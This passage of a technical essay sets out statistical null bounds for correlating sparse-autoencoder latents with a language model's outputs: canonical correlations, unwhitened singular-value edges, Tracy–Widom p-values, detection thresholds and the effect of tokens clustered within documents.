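At 20,000 tokens the sample is larger than N + M, so the canonical correlations are not forced to be 1, but noise alone can still produce one of about 0.977. A researcher could therefore distinguish only a nearly perfect relationship from chance. With a million tokens, the largest correlation expected from noise falls to 0.16, which is still about 27 times the pair bound for that sample size.

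At 10,000 tokens there are fewer tokens than features, so a regression fits every output perfectly. The usual whitening formula is also undefined, because it divides by the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX/T, some of which are zero.

### The band without whitening

A researcher can avoid this problem by taking the singular values of the original table of correlations, C = XᵀY/T. Partial least squares, a family of methods common in chemistry and neuroscience, starts from this matrix. The largest singular value of C is the largest covariance between a weighted sum of features and a weighted sum of outputs, where the squared weights on each side sum to 1. This covariance is the correlation between the two sums multiplied by their standard deviations. Those standard deviations also vary by chance, as the Marchenko–Pastur law describes, so the noise band is different.

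The same multiplication rule applies. The squared singular values are now the non-zero eigenvalues of the product of XXᵀ/T and YYᵀ/T. These matrices have Marchenko–Pastur eigenvalues where the projections had only ones and zeros. For the features,

z(t) = (1 + t)(n + t)/t.

The smallest value of this function for positive t is at t = √n, where it equals (1 + √n)², the edge found by Marchenko and Pastur. With the corresponding formula for the outputs, the rule gives

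z(t) = (1 + t)(n + t)(m + t)/t.

Bouchaud and colleagues cover this case in an appendix, where a misprint swaps the factors t and 1 + t. *Distribution of singular values in large sample cross-covariance matrices* (Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, 2025) studies the distribution in more detail, including samples with fewer observations than variables.

The equation for t is now a cubic, and the explicit formula for the density is long. The upper edge, however, needs only a few lines of code:

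1. Compute n = N/T and m = M/T.
2. Find the positive number t that satisfies 1/(1 + t) + 1/(n + t) + 1/(m + t) = 1/t.
3. The upper edge is the square root of (1 + t)(n + t)(m + t)/t.

The second step is to find the minimum of z(t) by setting the slope of its logarithm to zero. Clearing the fractions gives 2t³ + (1 + n + m)t² = nm. The left side increases with t for positive t, so there is exactly one positive solution. It lies between 0 and √(nm/(1 + n + m)), and repeatedly halving that interval will find it.

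In the running example, the solution is t = 0.03626. The three factors are 1.0363, 0.2001 and 0.0463, and dividing their product by t gives 0.2645. The square root of this is the edge, 0.514, compared with 0.494 with whitening. The recipe gives the edge for XᵀY/T, so the edge for XᵀY is T times as large.

*Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models* (Mergny and Zdeborová, 2025) gives an equivalent method for differently scaled data. The paper defines α as the number of variables per observation, but its formulas are correct if α is instead the number of observations per variable, T/N.

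The unwhitened edge is always higher than the whitened one. The unwhitened z(t) equals the whitened z(t) times (1 + t)², which exceeds 1 for every positive t, so its minimum is higher. When there are many tokens per variable, t is small and the edges nearly coincide. The sample correlations among the features and among the outputs are then close to zero, so whitening changes little.

The recipe also works when tokens are scarce. With only 100 prompts but still 16,384 features and 1,000 outputs, the upper edge is 53.8, and the 100 non-zero singular values lie between about 27 and 54. Their typical size is √(NM)/T, or about 40. Each prompt contributes one table to the sum XᵀY/T, formed by multiplying its feature values by its output values. The feature vectors of different prompts are nearly at right angles because they are so long, and the same is true of the output vectors. The contributions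 therefore hardly interfere, and each produces one singular value of roughly that size. Noise alone can produce a singular value of 50 here, which would look enormous to someone expecting a correlation between −1 and 1.

If only one set is much larger than the sample, the edge simplifies. For M far above T, it is approximately √m(1 + √n).

### A wrong limit for equal sets

Swain and colleagues also give simplified formulas for special cases. For equal numbers of features and outputs (n = m = q) and many observations per variable, so that q is small, they incorrectly give the upper edge without whitening as √(3q/2). With whitening, the edge is 2√(q(1 − q)), or about 2√q, which is 63% higher. They infer from this comparison that whitening adds noise.

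Their own exact formula contradicts the simplified one. Written in terms of q, it gives the squared edge as

q² + 5q/2 − 1/8 + (1 + 8q)^(3/2)/8.

For small q, the last two terms add to about 3q/2. The simplified formula keeps these but drops a larger term, 5q/2. Adding it back gives 4q, so the edge is 2√q, the same as with whitening.

For example, with 1,000 features, 1,000 outputs and 100,000 tokens, q is 0.01. The exact formula and the recipe above both give 0.201. The whitened edge is 0.199, while √(3q/2) is 0.122. If the data were pure noise, a researcher who used 0.122 as the threshold would mistake about a quarter of the 1,000 singular values for real links.

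The preprint had reached its third version by June 2025. *Better Together* (Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, 2025) cites it again, in a version dated April 2026, without correcting the limit. The error does not affect the formulas in that later work, which uses the approximation for sets of very unequal size. But correcting it removes the argument that whitening raises the noise in well-sampled data, because the whitened edge is slightly lower. Comparing the edges still can't show which method is better at finding real links, because whitening also changes the singular values that real links produce.

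### Whether to whiten

Bouchaud and colleagues prefer whitening because they want to know whether inputs and outputs are related, and the singular values of the unwhitened table also depend on correlations among the inputs and among the outputs. The method for calculating the unwhitened edge assumes that neither set has any internal correlation.

As an extreme case, suppose all 1,000 outputs in the running example are copies of one output that is unrelated to the features. Each column of the table then contains the same chance correlations, and the largest singular value is √1,000 × 0.405, or 12.8. This is so far above the edge of 0.514 that it looks like overwhelming evidence of a link. A researcher who whitened the outputs would find that they span only one dimension, and that the correct noise level is 0.405.

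Whitened singular values are also easier to interpret because they are correlations. An unwhitened singular value can be large because the correlation is high or because the weighted sums have high variance.

The main argument against whitening is that it needs many observations. Software can compute canonical correlations as long as T exceeds both N and M, but they are uninformative until T exceeds N + M by a good margin. Swain and colleagues leave canonical correlation analysis out of *Better Together* because they are interested in data with too few observations for it. They tested unwhitened methods on recordings of a Bengalese finch, with 304 examples of one syllable followed by another and more than 5,000 numbers describing each syllable.

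All their methods found the same leading pattern in most of the recordings, a shift in pitch shared by the two syllables. They then tried to recover it from a random tenth of the data, about 30 pairs. Analysing each syllable separately sometimes failed. The singular vectors of the unwhitened table always overlapped with the pattern from the larger sample by more than 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Canonical correlation analysis would not have worked, because with so few pairs every canonical correlation would have been 1.

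Even with enough data, whitening has a drawback when some variables are nearly redundant. Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.99. Their difference has a variance of 0.02, and whitening multiplies the difference by about 7 to bring its variance up to 1. This is useful if the difference reflects a real distinction between two similar concepts. If it is only an artefact of how the autoencoder was trained, whitening still gives it the same variance as every other direction, and the fit has one more way to match noise. Bouchaud and colleagues found their clearest link in the inflation data only after they dropped the combinations with the smallest variance.

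Dropping combinations lowers the edge because it reduces n. If a researcher keeps only the 5,000 combinations of features with the largest variance, the ratio n falls from 0.164 to 0.05, and the upper edge falls from 0.49 to 0.32. The formula remains valid as long as the researcher chooses the combinations without looking at the outputs. Choosing them by how well they predict the outputs is a form of fitting, which makes the edge for 5,000 variables too low. Dropping combinations can also discard the signal, because a combination with a small variance can still be the one that predicts the model's behaviour.

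Unwhitened singular values and canonical correlations both miss some links that the best possible statistical procedure could detect. Mergny and Zdeborová study data in which each set contains a hidden component and the two components are partly correlated. They prove when such a component produces a singular value above the unwhitened noise band, and compare this with the known limits for canonical correlations and for the best possible procedure. When the correlation between the components is weak, the unwhitened table can miss even a component that is visible in the features' own correlation matrix. A real link can therefore exist even when the largest singular value is inside the noise band.

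## Chance variation at the edge and the weakest detectable link

The upper edge of 0.494 in the running example is a limit for infinitely large matrices. In a finite scan of pure noise, the top canonical correlation lands slightly above or below it. A researcher who observes 0.496 therefore needs to know how far above the edge chance alone can push the top correlation. A real link can also be too weak to push it above the edge.

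### The Tracy–Widom law

In the scan of single pairs, the many correlations are nearly independent, so the largest follows a Gumbel distribution. Canonical correlations are strongly dependent. Under the Gaussian null, the joint density of their squares θ₁, θ₂, … contains the product of all the differences |θᵢ − θⱼ|, which is close to zero whenever two squares nearly coincide. The values therefore spread out evenly, and the largest varies very little.

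The density of the noise band falls to zero at the upper edge like the square root of the distance to it, so the number of squared canonical correlations within a distance δ of the edge is roughly proportional to T · δ^(3/2). This number is about 1 when δ is of order T^(−2/3), so the largest value varies by chance on about that scale. An ordinary average over T tokens varies more, on a scale of T^(−1/2).

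Craig Tracy and Harold Widom derived the distribution in the 1990s while studying the largest eigenvalue of a random symmetric matrix. The version for real-valued data, F₁, has a mean of −1.21, a standard deviation of 1.27, a 95th percentile of 0.98 and a 99th percentile of 2.02. The lower tail falls off faster than the upper one because the largest eigenvalue can be unusually low only if all the eigenvalues below it are squeezed closer together.

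### Johnstone's approximation

To use F₁ we have to know where to centre it and how far to stretch it. Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, derived both constants for the squared canonical correlation on the logit scale, W = ln(r²/(1 − r²)). The logit stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, which improves the approximation when the edge is close to 1. For N features, M outputs and T observations, with every column's mean subtracted, the formulas are

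sin²(γ/2) = (min(N, M) − ½)/(T − 2)

sin²(φ/2) = (max(N, M) − ½)/(T − 2)

μ = 2 ln tan((φ + γ)/2)

σ³ = 16 / [(T − 2)² · sin²(φ + γ) · sin φ · sin γ].

Under the null, (W − μ)/σ approximately follows F₁. The formulas apply only to whitened data with N + M < T, so the unwhitened edge of 0.514 needs its own constants or a simulation.

Suppose the top canonical correlation in the running example is 0.496. The calculation then goes as follows:

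1. The angles are γ = 0.2003 and φ = 0.8335.
2. They give μ = −1.1298 and σ = 0.00245.
3. The observed r² is 0.2460, so W = −1.1200.
4. The standardized value is (−1.1200 + 1.1298)/0.00245, or 4.0.
5. F₁ exceeds 4.0 with a probability of about 0.0002, which is the p-value.

Although 0.496 is only 0.002 above the edge, pure noise would produce a value that large in only about one scan in 5,000. The top value would fall between 0.4927 and 0.4946 in 90% of pure-noise scans. The edge is therefore a good threshold at this sample size, and a threshold of 0.4946 keeps the chance of a false discovery at 5%.

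Chance has a larger effect in smaller samples. In the inflation data of Bouchaud and colleagues, which cover only 265 months, the edge is about 0.80 and the same formulas give a 90% range of 0.77 to 0.81. The top canonical correlation between indicators and prices from the same month was 0.87. The corresponding p-value is less than one in ten million if the months are independent and the values are Gaussian. Some of these series contain extreme values, so the true p-value is probably larger.

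Johnstone tested the approximation on 10,000 simulated pairs of matrices for each of several sizes. With matrices of dimension 5 and only 15 degrees of freedom in total, the top value stayed below the nominal 95th percentile in 95.9% of the simulations. *Approximate null distribution of the largest root in multivariate analysis* (Johnstone, 2009) also reports simulations of non-Gaussian data, with 100 observations of 20 and 10 variables. F₁ still fitted the central 99% of the results when the values were random signs or came from a moderately heavy-tailed distribution, but much heavier tails can invalidate the approximation.

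That paper also warns about a p-value that the statistical packages SAS and R (through an add-on) reported by default. This p-value came from the F distribution, which would be correct only if the researcher had fixed one side's weights in advance. In a comparison of 48 apple trees grown on six kinds of rootstock, the default p-value was about 200 times too small, while the Tracy–Widom p-value was about 15 times too large, an error in the safe direction. The default is much further off with thousands of variables. In the running example, a canonical correlation of 0.49 is ordinary noise, but its square would be 46 standard deviations above the expected value if the combination of outputs had been fixed in advance, as the default assumes.

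Once the first canonical correlation is clearly real, a researcher may want to test the second. Johnstone proves that the null distribution with k fewer variables in one of the two sets gives a safe threshold for the (k + 1)th value. One example used 138 samples of Canadian wheat, with five measurements of the grain and four of the flour. The second squared canonical correlation was 0.554, far above the 99% threshold of 0.166. The third was 0.056, well within the range of noise.

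### The weakest link that leaves the band

In 2005 Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché described how a single real component, or spike, affects the largest eigenvalue of a large random matrix. Suppose that a hidden quantity influences many features and raises the variance of one weighted sum of them from 1 to 1 + a². In the large-matrix limit, the largest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix stays at the Marchenko–Pastur edge, (1 + √n)², until a² exceeds √n. Above that point it separates from the band and moves to (1 + a²)(1 + n/a²). This abrupt change is called the BBP transition, after the three researchers' initials. In the running example √n is 0.405, so a component must add more than 40.5% to the variance to be visible in the eigenvalues.

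Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, proved the corresponding result for links between two sets. Let ρ be a true canonical correlation, the value that an infinite sample would give. The sample value leaves the noise band only if

ρ² > √( mn / ((1 − m)(1 − n)) ).

Above this threshold, the squared sample value approaches

(1 − n)(1 − m)ρ² + n(1 − m) + m(1 − n) + nm/ρ².

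The two formulas are consistent. In the second formula, the first term grows with ρ² and the last term shrinks, so the sum is smallest where the two are equal, which is exactly when ρ² is at the threshold. The sum there is (√(n(1 − m)) + √(m(1 − n)))², the square of the upper edge, so the sample value leaves the band continuously.

For the running example, mn/((1 − m)(1 − n)) is 0.00198. Its square root is 0.0445, and the square root of that is 0.211. A combination of features must therefore have a true correlation of more than 0.21 with a combination of outputs before the spectrum gives any sign of it:

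| True canonical correlation | Top sample value |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.211 | 0.494 |
| 0.25 | 0.499 |
| 0.30 | 0.513 |
| 0.40 | 0.560 |
| 0.50 | 0.620 |
| 0.70 | 0.761 |

A researcher can also correct for overfitting by reading the table from right to left. For example, a sample value of 0.56 is evidence of a link with a true correlation of 0.40.

A link below the threshold leaves the top value almost exactly where it would be without the link. Bao and colleagues show that the difference is about 1/T, which is smaller than the chance variation of about T^(−2/3). In their simulations, with sets of 500 and 1,000 variables and 5,000 observations, the threshold for ρ² was 0.17 and the squared edge was 0.5. Links with ρ² of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 produced squared sample values near 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54. For a fourth link, with ρ² of 0.16, the sample value stayed at the edge.

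These proofs assume Gaussian data. Ma and Yang (2021), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations*, found the same transition for other distributions, provided the underlying independent variables satisfy a condition on their fourth moments.

More data lowers the threshold. In terms of the original counts it is

ρ⁴ = NM / ((T − N)(T − M)),

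so for large T the weakest visible correlation is approximately (NM)^(1/4)/√T. With 16,384 features and 1,000 outputs, it is 0.70 for 20,000 tokens, 0.32 for 50,000 and 0.064 for a million.

### Shared signals in the unwhitened table

Whitening is not always the best way to find a weak link. Mergny and Zdeborová worked out the transition for the unwhitened table of correlations. In their model, one hidden quantity adds variance a² to a weighted sum of features, another adds b² to a weighted sum of outputs, and the two have a correlation of ρ. Everything else is independent Gaussian noise. (The formulas in the first version of the paper lacked a term, which the revised version restores.) Let t be the number from the recipe for the unwhitened edge, 0.03626 in the running example, and write A = a²t/n and B = b²t/m. As long as A and B are both below 1, the link is visible when

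(1 − A)(1 − B) < ρ²AB(1 + 1/t).

Suppose a² = 0.39, b² = 0.098 and the hidden quantities are identical, so ρ = 1. Neither quantity is visible in its own block, because a² and b² are below the thresholds √n = 0.405 and √m = 0.1. The canonical correlation is 0.158, too weak to leave the whitened band. In the unwhitened table, however, the left side of the inequality is 0.59 and the right side is 0.88. The top singular value is 0.517, slightly above the edge of 0.514, so the shared signal is visible there.

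Mergny and Zdeborová prove that in this model the unwhitened table reveals every link that canonical correlations reveal, and some that canonical correlations miss. This advantage depends on the noise being uncorrelated within each set, which is rarely true of a model's features or logits.

Swain and colleagues found similar regions in an approximate model with one variable per observation in one set and 20 per observation in the other. Visibility there depends roughly on the product of the two signal strengths, so a strong signal in the smaller set can compensate for a weak one in the larger set. They also stacked both sets into a joint matrix, which contains all the information in the table of correlations and more. When the sets had very different sizes, a signal visible in the table was sometimes not visible in the joint matrix, because the correlations within the larger set added more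 noise than information. In the example above, the signal would be visible in the joint matrix too, because a² + b² is 0.488, which exceeds the threshold for the stacked data, √(n + m), or 0.417.

When the hidden quantities are only partly correlated, analyzing the blocks separately can be a better way to detect the link. Let a² be 0.5, b² be 0.12 and ρ be 0.5. Both components are now visible in their own blocks, but the unwhitened table shows no link, because the left side of the inequality is 0.50 and the right side is 0.34. A researcher could instead correlate the leading components of the two blocks. This correlation is about 0.03 according to standard formulas for spiked matrices, nearly ten times the noise level of 0.0032. That noise level applies because neither component's weights depend on the other block.

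Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, prove that the unwhitened table reveals the shared components whenever separate analyses reveal all of them. Mergny and Zdeborová's formula agrees for perfectly correlated components, but the example above shows that the guarantee can't extend to weakly correlated ones. *Optimal Spectral Algorithms for Correlated Two-view Models in High Dimensions* (2026), a more recent attempt to close such gaps, treats pairs of symmetric matrices that are each too noisy to be informative alone. Its method detects their shared signal once the correlation passes a threshold, without prior knowledge of the signal strengths.

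Structure in one set alone can also push an unwhitened singular value above the edge, as the 1,000 copied outputs did. Léger and Chatelain show that a single component is enough if it is strong. In the running example, A or B must exceed 1, which requires a² above 4.5 or b² above 0.28. A group of logits that rise and fall together could easily reach the threshold for b². Counting the singular values above the edge can also overstate the number of correlated pairs, since one partly correlated pair of hidden quantities can produce two.

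### Which scan finds which link

For large samples, the pair bound is √(2 ln(NM))/√T and the spectral threshold is about (NM)^(1/4)/√T. Both fall at the same rate as the sample grows, but in the running example the spectral threshold is about 11 times the pair bound. The pair bound applies to single pairs and the spectral threshold to weighted combinations, so the lower bound does not make the pair scan more powerful in general.

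Suppose first that one latent has a true correlation of 0.05 with one logit and nothing else is related. The observed correlation would lie about ten standard deviations above the 5% threshold for pairs, which is 0.0188. Even a true correlation of 0.025 would pass in about 97% of samples. In the spectrum, the same 0.05 link is a canonical correlation of 0.05, far below 0.211. Detecting it there would require about 1.6 million tokens.

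Suppose a combination of all 16,384 features has a true correlation of 0.4 with a combination of all 1,000 outputs, with equal weights on each side and no correlations within either set. Each single pair then has a correlation of 0.4/√(16,384 × 1,000), or 0.0001, which is a thirtieth of the standard deviation of the noise, so no scan of single pairs could find it. The top sample canonical correlation is 0.560, with a standard deviation of about 0.002 by Bao and colleagues' formula. This is well above 0.4946, the level that noise exceeds in only 5% of scans.

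Both scans miss a third kind of link. If all the features together have a true correlation of 0.15 with a single logit, each feature's share of that correlation is about 0.001, and 0.15 is also too weak to detect in the spectrum. Regressing each output separately on all the features would find the link. Under the null, such a regression explains a fraction 0.164 of the variance, with a standard deviation of 0.0017. The link raises the explained fraction to 0.183, well above the threshold of 0.170 for testing 1,000 outputs.

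| True link | Single pairs | Each output on all features | Canonical correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature and one output, 0.05 | found | missed | missed |
| All features and one output, 0.15 | missed | found | missed |
| All features and all outputs, 0.40 | missed | missed | found |

A researcher who doesn't know which kind of link to expect can run all three tests and allow each a third of the 5% error rate. This raises the threshold for pairs only from 0.0188 to 0.0193 and changes the other two thresholds even less.

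Most real links probably lie between these extremes. If the correlation of 0.4 is spread evenly over 2,000 pairs (say 50 features and 40 outputs), each pair has a true correlation of 0.009. Noise will push one or two of the measured correlations above the threshold, so the pair scan usually finds part of the link, but with 5,000 pairs it usually finds nothing.

A significant pair also gives a researcher one feature and one output to examine, whereas a significant canonical correlation comes with 17,384 fitted weights. Just above the detection threshold, the fitted direction has almost no overlap with the true one, so a researcher can be confident that some link exists but unable to tell which features are responsible.

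## Tokens that are not independent observations

The pair bound of 0.018 and the upper edge of 0.494 are both calculated as if the running example's 100,000 tokens were independent draws. Real tokens come in documents, and tokens in the same document share a topic, a language and a format. Suppose the text consists of 200 documents of 500 tokens each, six are court judgments, and two of those happen to concern shipping accidents. A latent for legal language and the logit of "ship" are then high together on 1,000 tokens, so a coincidence in two documents looks like strong evidence of a link.

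### Bartlett's formula

Since the correlation r is an average of T products, its variance is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of products, divided by T². If the standardized feature x and output y are independent of each other, the covariance between the products at tokens s and t is

E[x_s y_s x_t y_t] = E[x_s x_t] · E[y_s y_t] = ρx(s,t) · ρy(s,t),

where ρx(s,t) is the correlation between the feature's values at the two tokens, and ρy(s,t) is the same for the output. Often these autocorrelations depend only on the lag k, the distance between the tokens. There are T − k pairs of tokens at lag k, and the sum counts each pair twice, so

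Var(r) = (1/T) · [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/T) ρx(k) ρy(k)],

with k running from 1 to T − 1. For independent tokens the bracket is 1 and the variance is the familiar 1/T. Otherwise, T divided by the bracket is the effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would produce the same noise.

The statistician M. S. Bartlett published the first version in 1935, for autocorrelations that fall geometrically with the lag. If ρx(k) = aᵏ and ρy(k) = bᵏ, the bracket is approximately (1 + ab)/(1 − ab). With a = b = 0.9 it is 9.5, so 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 10,500 independent observations, and the pair bound rises to 0.056.

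Noise grows only when the feature and the output are both persistent, because the formula multiplies their autocorrelations. Suppose a feature stays high for a whole document while the output varies independently from token to token. Their products then have independent random signs and cancel as well as they would for independent tokens. This agrees with Zhang's theorem, which allows any dependence between the output's values at different tokens if the features are independent from token to token.

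Brain-imaging data show the same pattern. In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with 114 regions in another person's. The recordings had no reason to be related, yet about 35% of the correlations were significant at the 5% level. A correction that extends Bartlett's formula reduced this to 2.6%. The first person's region was strongly autocorrelated, but the correction made practically no difference to its correlation with a region of the second brain that had almost no autocorrelation.

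### Documents as clusters

For text, a simple model is that any two tokens from the same document have the same correlation, ρx for the feature and ρy for the output, and that different documents are independent. Each token then has L − 1 companions in its document of L tokens, and the bracket becomes

1 + (L − 1) ρx ρy.

With 500 tokens per document and correlations of 0.3 on both sides, this is 1 + 499 × 0.09, or 45.9. The effective sample size is about 2,200, and the pair bound rises from 0.018 to about 0.12. Other combinations give:

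| Feature's within-document correlation | Output's within-document correlation | Effective sample size | Pair bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 100,000 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 16,700 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2,200 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.39 |

In the last row, all tokens in a document have the same values, so the effective sample size is the number of documents, and the pair bound comes from the small-sample formula. The second row shows that even a very weak document effect in the output matters when documents are long.

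Taking more tokens from each document hardly helps. With 5,000 tokens from each of the 200 documents, the researcher would have a million tokens, but the effective sample size would still be about 2,200. If the original 100,000 tokens came instead from 2,000 documents of 50 tokens each, the effective sample size would be 18,500 and the pair bound 0.042.

An estimate of ρx is (LV − 1)/(L − 1), where V is the variance across documents of the standardized feature's average in each document. This estimate can mislead if the correlation fades within a document, because the noise depends on the average product of the two autocorrelations, which can be much larger than the product of their averages. In the geometric example with a = b = 0.9, the average correlation within a document of 500 tokens is only 0.035 for both the feature and the output. The clustered formula then gives a factor of 1.6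 instead of the correct 9.4.

It is safer to estimate the autocorrelations at each lag and add up their products. Estimates at long lags are mostly noise, so Afyouni and colleagues review rules for cutting them off, for example at a fifth of the series' length. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a test that uses the sum to estimate Var(r), then replaces T in the usual t test with an effective sample size of 1 + 1/Var(r). If the variance estimate is negative, which can happen by chance, the test uses 1/T instead.

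Every pair in a scan has its own effective sample size. A correlation of 0.05 is 16 standard deviations from zero for two quantities that vary freely from token to token, but only 2.3 for a pair with within-document correlations of 0.3. Ranking pairs by raw correlation therefore favours persistent features. A researcher can avoid this by dividing each correlation by its own standard deviation and comparing the result with √(2 ln P), which is 5.76 in the running example.

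Another option is to subtract each document's mean from the feature, so that the scan compares only tokens within the same document. Under the constant-correlation model, this returns the pair bound to about 0.018. However, the scan then misses links that exist only between documents, such as one between a latent for a topic and the model's poor performance on that topic.

Document clustering also affects tests on held-out data. If a researcher fits a regression on a random half of the tokens and tests it on the other half, the same documents appear in both halves, and the regression can score well by fitting patterns specific to those documents. The test therefore needs tokens from documents that were not used in the fit.

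### How persistent language-model features are

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how many consecutive tokens sparse-autoencoder latents stay active in five language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The median run length increased with depth, then levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the network. Frequently active latents have longer runs by chance alone, so they also shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which leaves every latent's firing rate unchanged. The increase with depth largely disappeared in the shuffled data, so firing rates do not explain it.

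They also found that the autocorrelation of the full activation vectors leveled off above zero at long lags, and that this plateau was higher in deeper layers. The plateau reflects the average activation of each sequence and corresponds to the constant within-document correlation in the clustered formula. A scan of a deep layer therefore probably has a smaller effective sample size than a scan of an early layer on the same text.

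*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares natural documents with sequences of sentences from different documents. After a latent fired, the activations stayed aligned with its direction for longer in the natural documents, so some of the persistence comes from the document as a whole. The paper also introduces an autoencoder that learns how quickly each latent should fade. Most latents faded quickly, but a small group faded slowly and tracked the subject of the text. If ordinary latents are similarly divided, a few slow ones will produce most of the largest spurious correlations.

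A latent's activations can be correlated across a document even when its runs are short. According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), latents for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions in a text. A latent that fires on a random 30% of the tokens in 2% of the documents, and nowhere else, has a firing rate of 0.6% and runs that average only 1.4 tokens, but its within-document correlation is 0.30. There seems to be no published survey of this correlation for individual latents, so the 0.3 in the running example is an assumption, though this calculation shows that it is plausible for a latent tied to a topic.

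Documents may not be independent either, because researchers often put several in one context window and the model can carry information from one to the next. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined unrelated texts and examined latents trained to vary smoothly. Most switched on and off at the boundaries between texts, but some continued to fire in later texts. When documents share a context window, the independent unit is the whole window.

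### The noise band for dependent tokens

Dependence between tokens also widens the noise band. For a single set of variables, *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples* (Burda, Jurkiewicz and Wacław) derives the eigenvalue distribution for any correlations between observations. When N/T is small, this distribution is close to the Marchenko–Pastur law with N/T multiplied by a constant. The constant is Bartlett's factor for two series with the same autocorrelation, so the approximation amounts to replacing T with the effective sample size.

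The approximation is less accurate when N/T is larger or the dependence lasts longer. One of their examples has 18 stocks, 255 observations and a correlation time of 10 observations. For uncorrelated variables with these dimensions, the exact formula gives an upper edge of 3.85, but the Marchenko–Pastur law with the effective sample size gives 3.39, so a threshold based on the approximation would be too low.

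The error is much larger for text in documents. The following table uses the running example with 200 documents and within-document correlations of 0.3 for all features and outputs:

| Largest value from noise | Independent tokens | Formula with effective sample size | Clustered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of a single pair | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix | 1.97 | 14 | 31 |
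| Singular value of the unwhitened table | 0.51 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.49 | not defined | at least 0.91 |

The effective sample size works for single pairs because only the variance of r matters there. The other quantities also depend on how the noise spreads over directions. Replacing T with the effective sample size spreads the extra noise evenly, but the documents concentrate it in 200 directions, one per document. The features' eigenvalues therefore split into two groups, with 200 between about 20 and 31 and the rest below 2. A researcher who expected a Marchenko–Pastur band might mistake the upper group for 200 real components.

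For canonical correlations, an effective sample size of 2,200 is smaller than the number of features, so the edge formula no longer applies. The true noise level is still below 1, because the 100,000 tokens are not exact copies. Some weighted sum of the 1,000 outputs has about 82% of its variance between documents. With 82 features for every document, a regression can reproduce about 98% of the between-document variance and about 16% of the remaining variance. It therefore explains 83% of the total variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.91.

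If the features are persistent but the outputs are independent Gaussian values, the edge of the canonical correlations stays at 0.49, because the outputs still span a random subspace. But the unwhitened edge rises from 0.51 to 0.81, because persistence increases the largest sample variance that a weighted sum of features can have.

Yao (2011), in *A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series*, gives a numerical method for calculating the eigenvalue distribution for one set of variables from the complete autocorrelation function. The band has a fixed upper edge only if the sum of the autocorrelations converges. Hisakado and Kaneko (2023), in *Deformation of Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the correlated time series*, study autocorrelations that decay as a power of the lag, k^(−γ). They show that the average squared eigenvalue grows without limit when γ is ½ or less, and infer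 that the largest eigenvalue is finite above ½. The inference is wrong, because a few very large eigenvalues need not affect the average. The largest eigenvalue diverges for γ up to 1, so between ½ and 1 the upper edge keeps growing even though the effective sample size grows in proportion to T.

### Random walks and nonsense correlations

In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step, so the effect of each step never fades. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that unrelated series of this kind often have large correlations, which he called "nonsense correlations". Peter Phillips proved in 1986 that these correlations don't shrink as the series get longer.

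Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, cite a 2017 calculation that the correlation between two long, independent random walks has a variance of 0.2405, or a standard deviation of 0.49. Two unrelated walks of 100,000 steps therefore provide about as much evidence as five independent Gaussian observations, which would give about the same variance. The largest correlation in a scan of many such walks would be close to 1.

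Persistence in only one of the two series does not have this effect. Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that the correlation between a random walk and a stationary series (one whose statistical properties stay the same over time) approaches zero as the sample grows. The effect also disappears in long samples when both series are persistent but tend to return to their means. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation of two AR(1)* (2023) cites a proof that the correlation between two such series, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution.

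In *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, Meijer (2021) correlated the firing rates of about 40,000 mouse neurons with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time of the recordings. About 70% of the neurons correlated significantly with one of the prices, and about 35% still did after a Bonferroni correction. The correction could not remove the problem because each comparison still greatly underestimated the noise. The example was satirical, but The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes the error as common in systems neuroscience.

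A different measure of association doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and Xie studied distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships and is zero in the population only if two variables are independent. In their simulations of unrelated random walks, its average was 0.51 for 50 observations and 0.50 for 5,000. They also prove that the usual permutation test, which shuffles the time points of one series, almost always reports a relationship when the walks are long. The shuffling destroys the persistence that caused the correlation, so the shuffled data understate how much correlation arises by chance. For text, shuffling whole documents avoids this if the documents are independent.

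The closest equivalent in interpretability is a scan over checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Each checkpoint's weights are the previous weights plus updates, so many features and outputs drift together even when they are unrelated. Correlating the changes between checkpoints removes much of this drift. In Zhu and Xie's simulations with 5,000 observations, the average distance correlation was 0.50 for the random walks but only 0.025 for their steps.

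## Features that rarely fire and activations with extreme values

A sparse-autoencoder latent is far from Gaussian, even when tokens are independent of one another. It is zero on almost every token, and its few non-zero values can be large. Many non-Gaussian variables obey the same null bounds as Gaussian ones, and latents that rarely fire technically meet the conditions for this. At realistic sample sizes, however, their chance correlations can far exceed the pair bound.

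### Which results hold without Gaussian data

Mathematicians call a result universal if it holds for many distributions of the individual values. For independent, standardized values, and with the number of variables growing in proportion to the number of observations, each part of the theory limits extreme values differently:

| Result | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Marchenko–Pastur noise band | finite variance |
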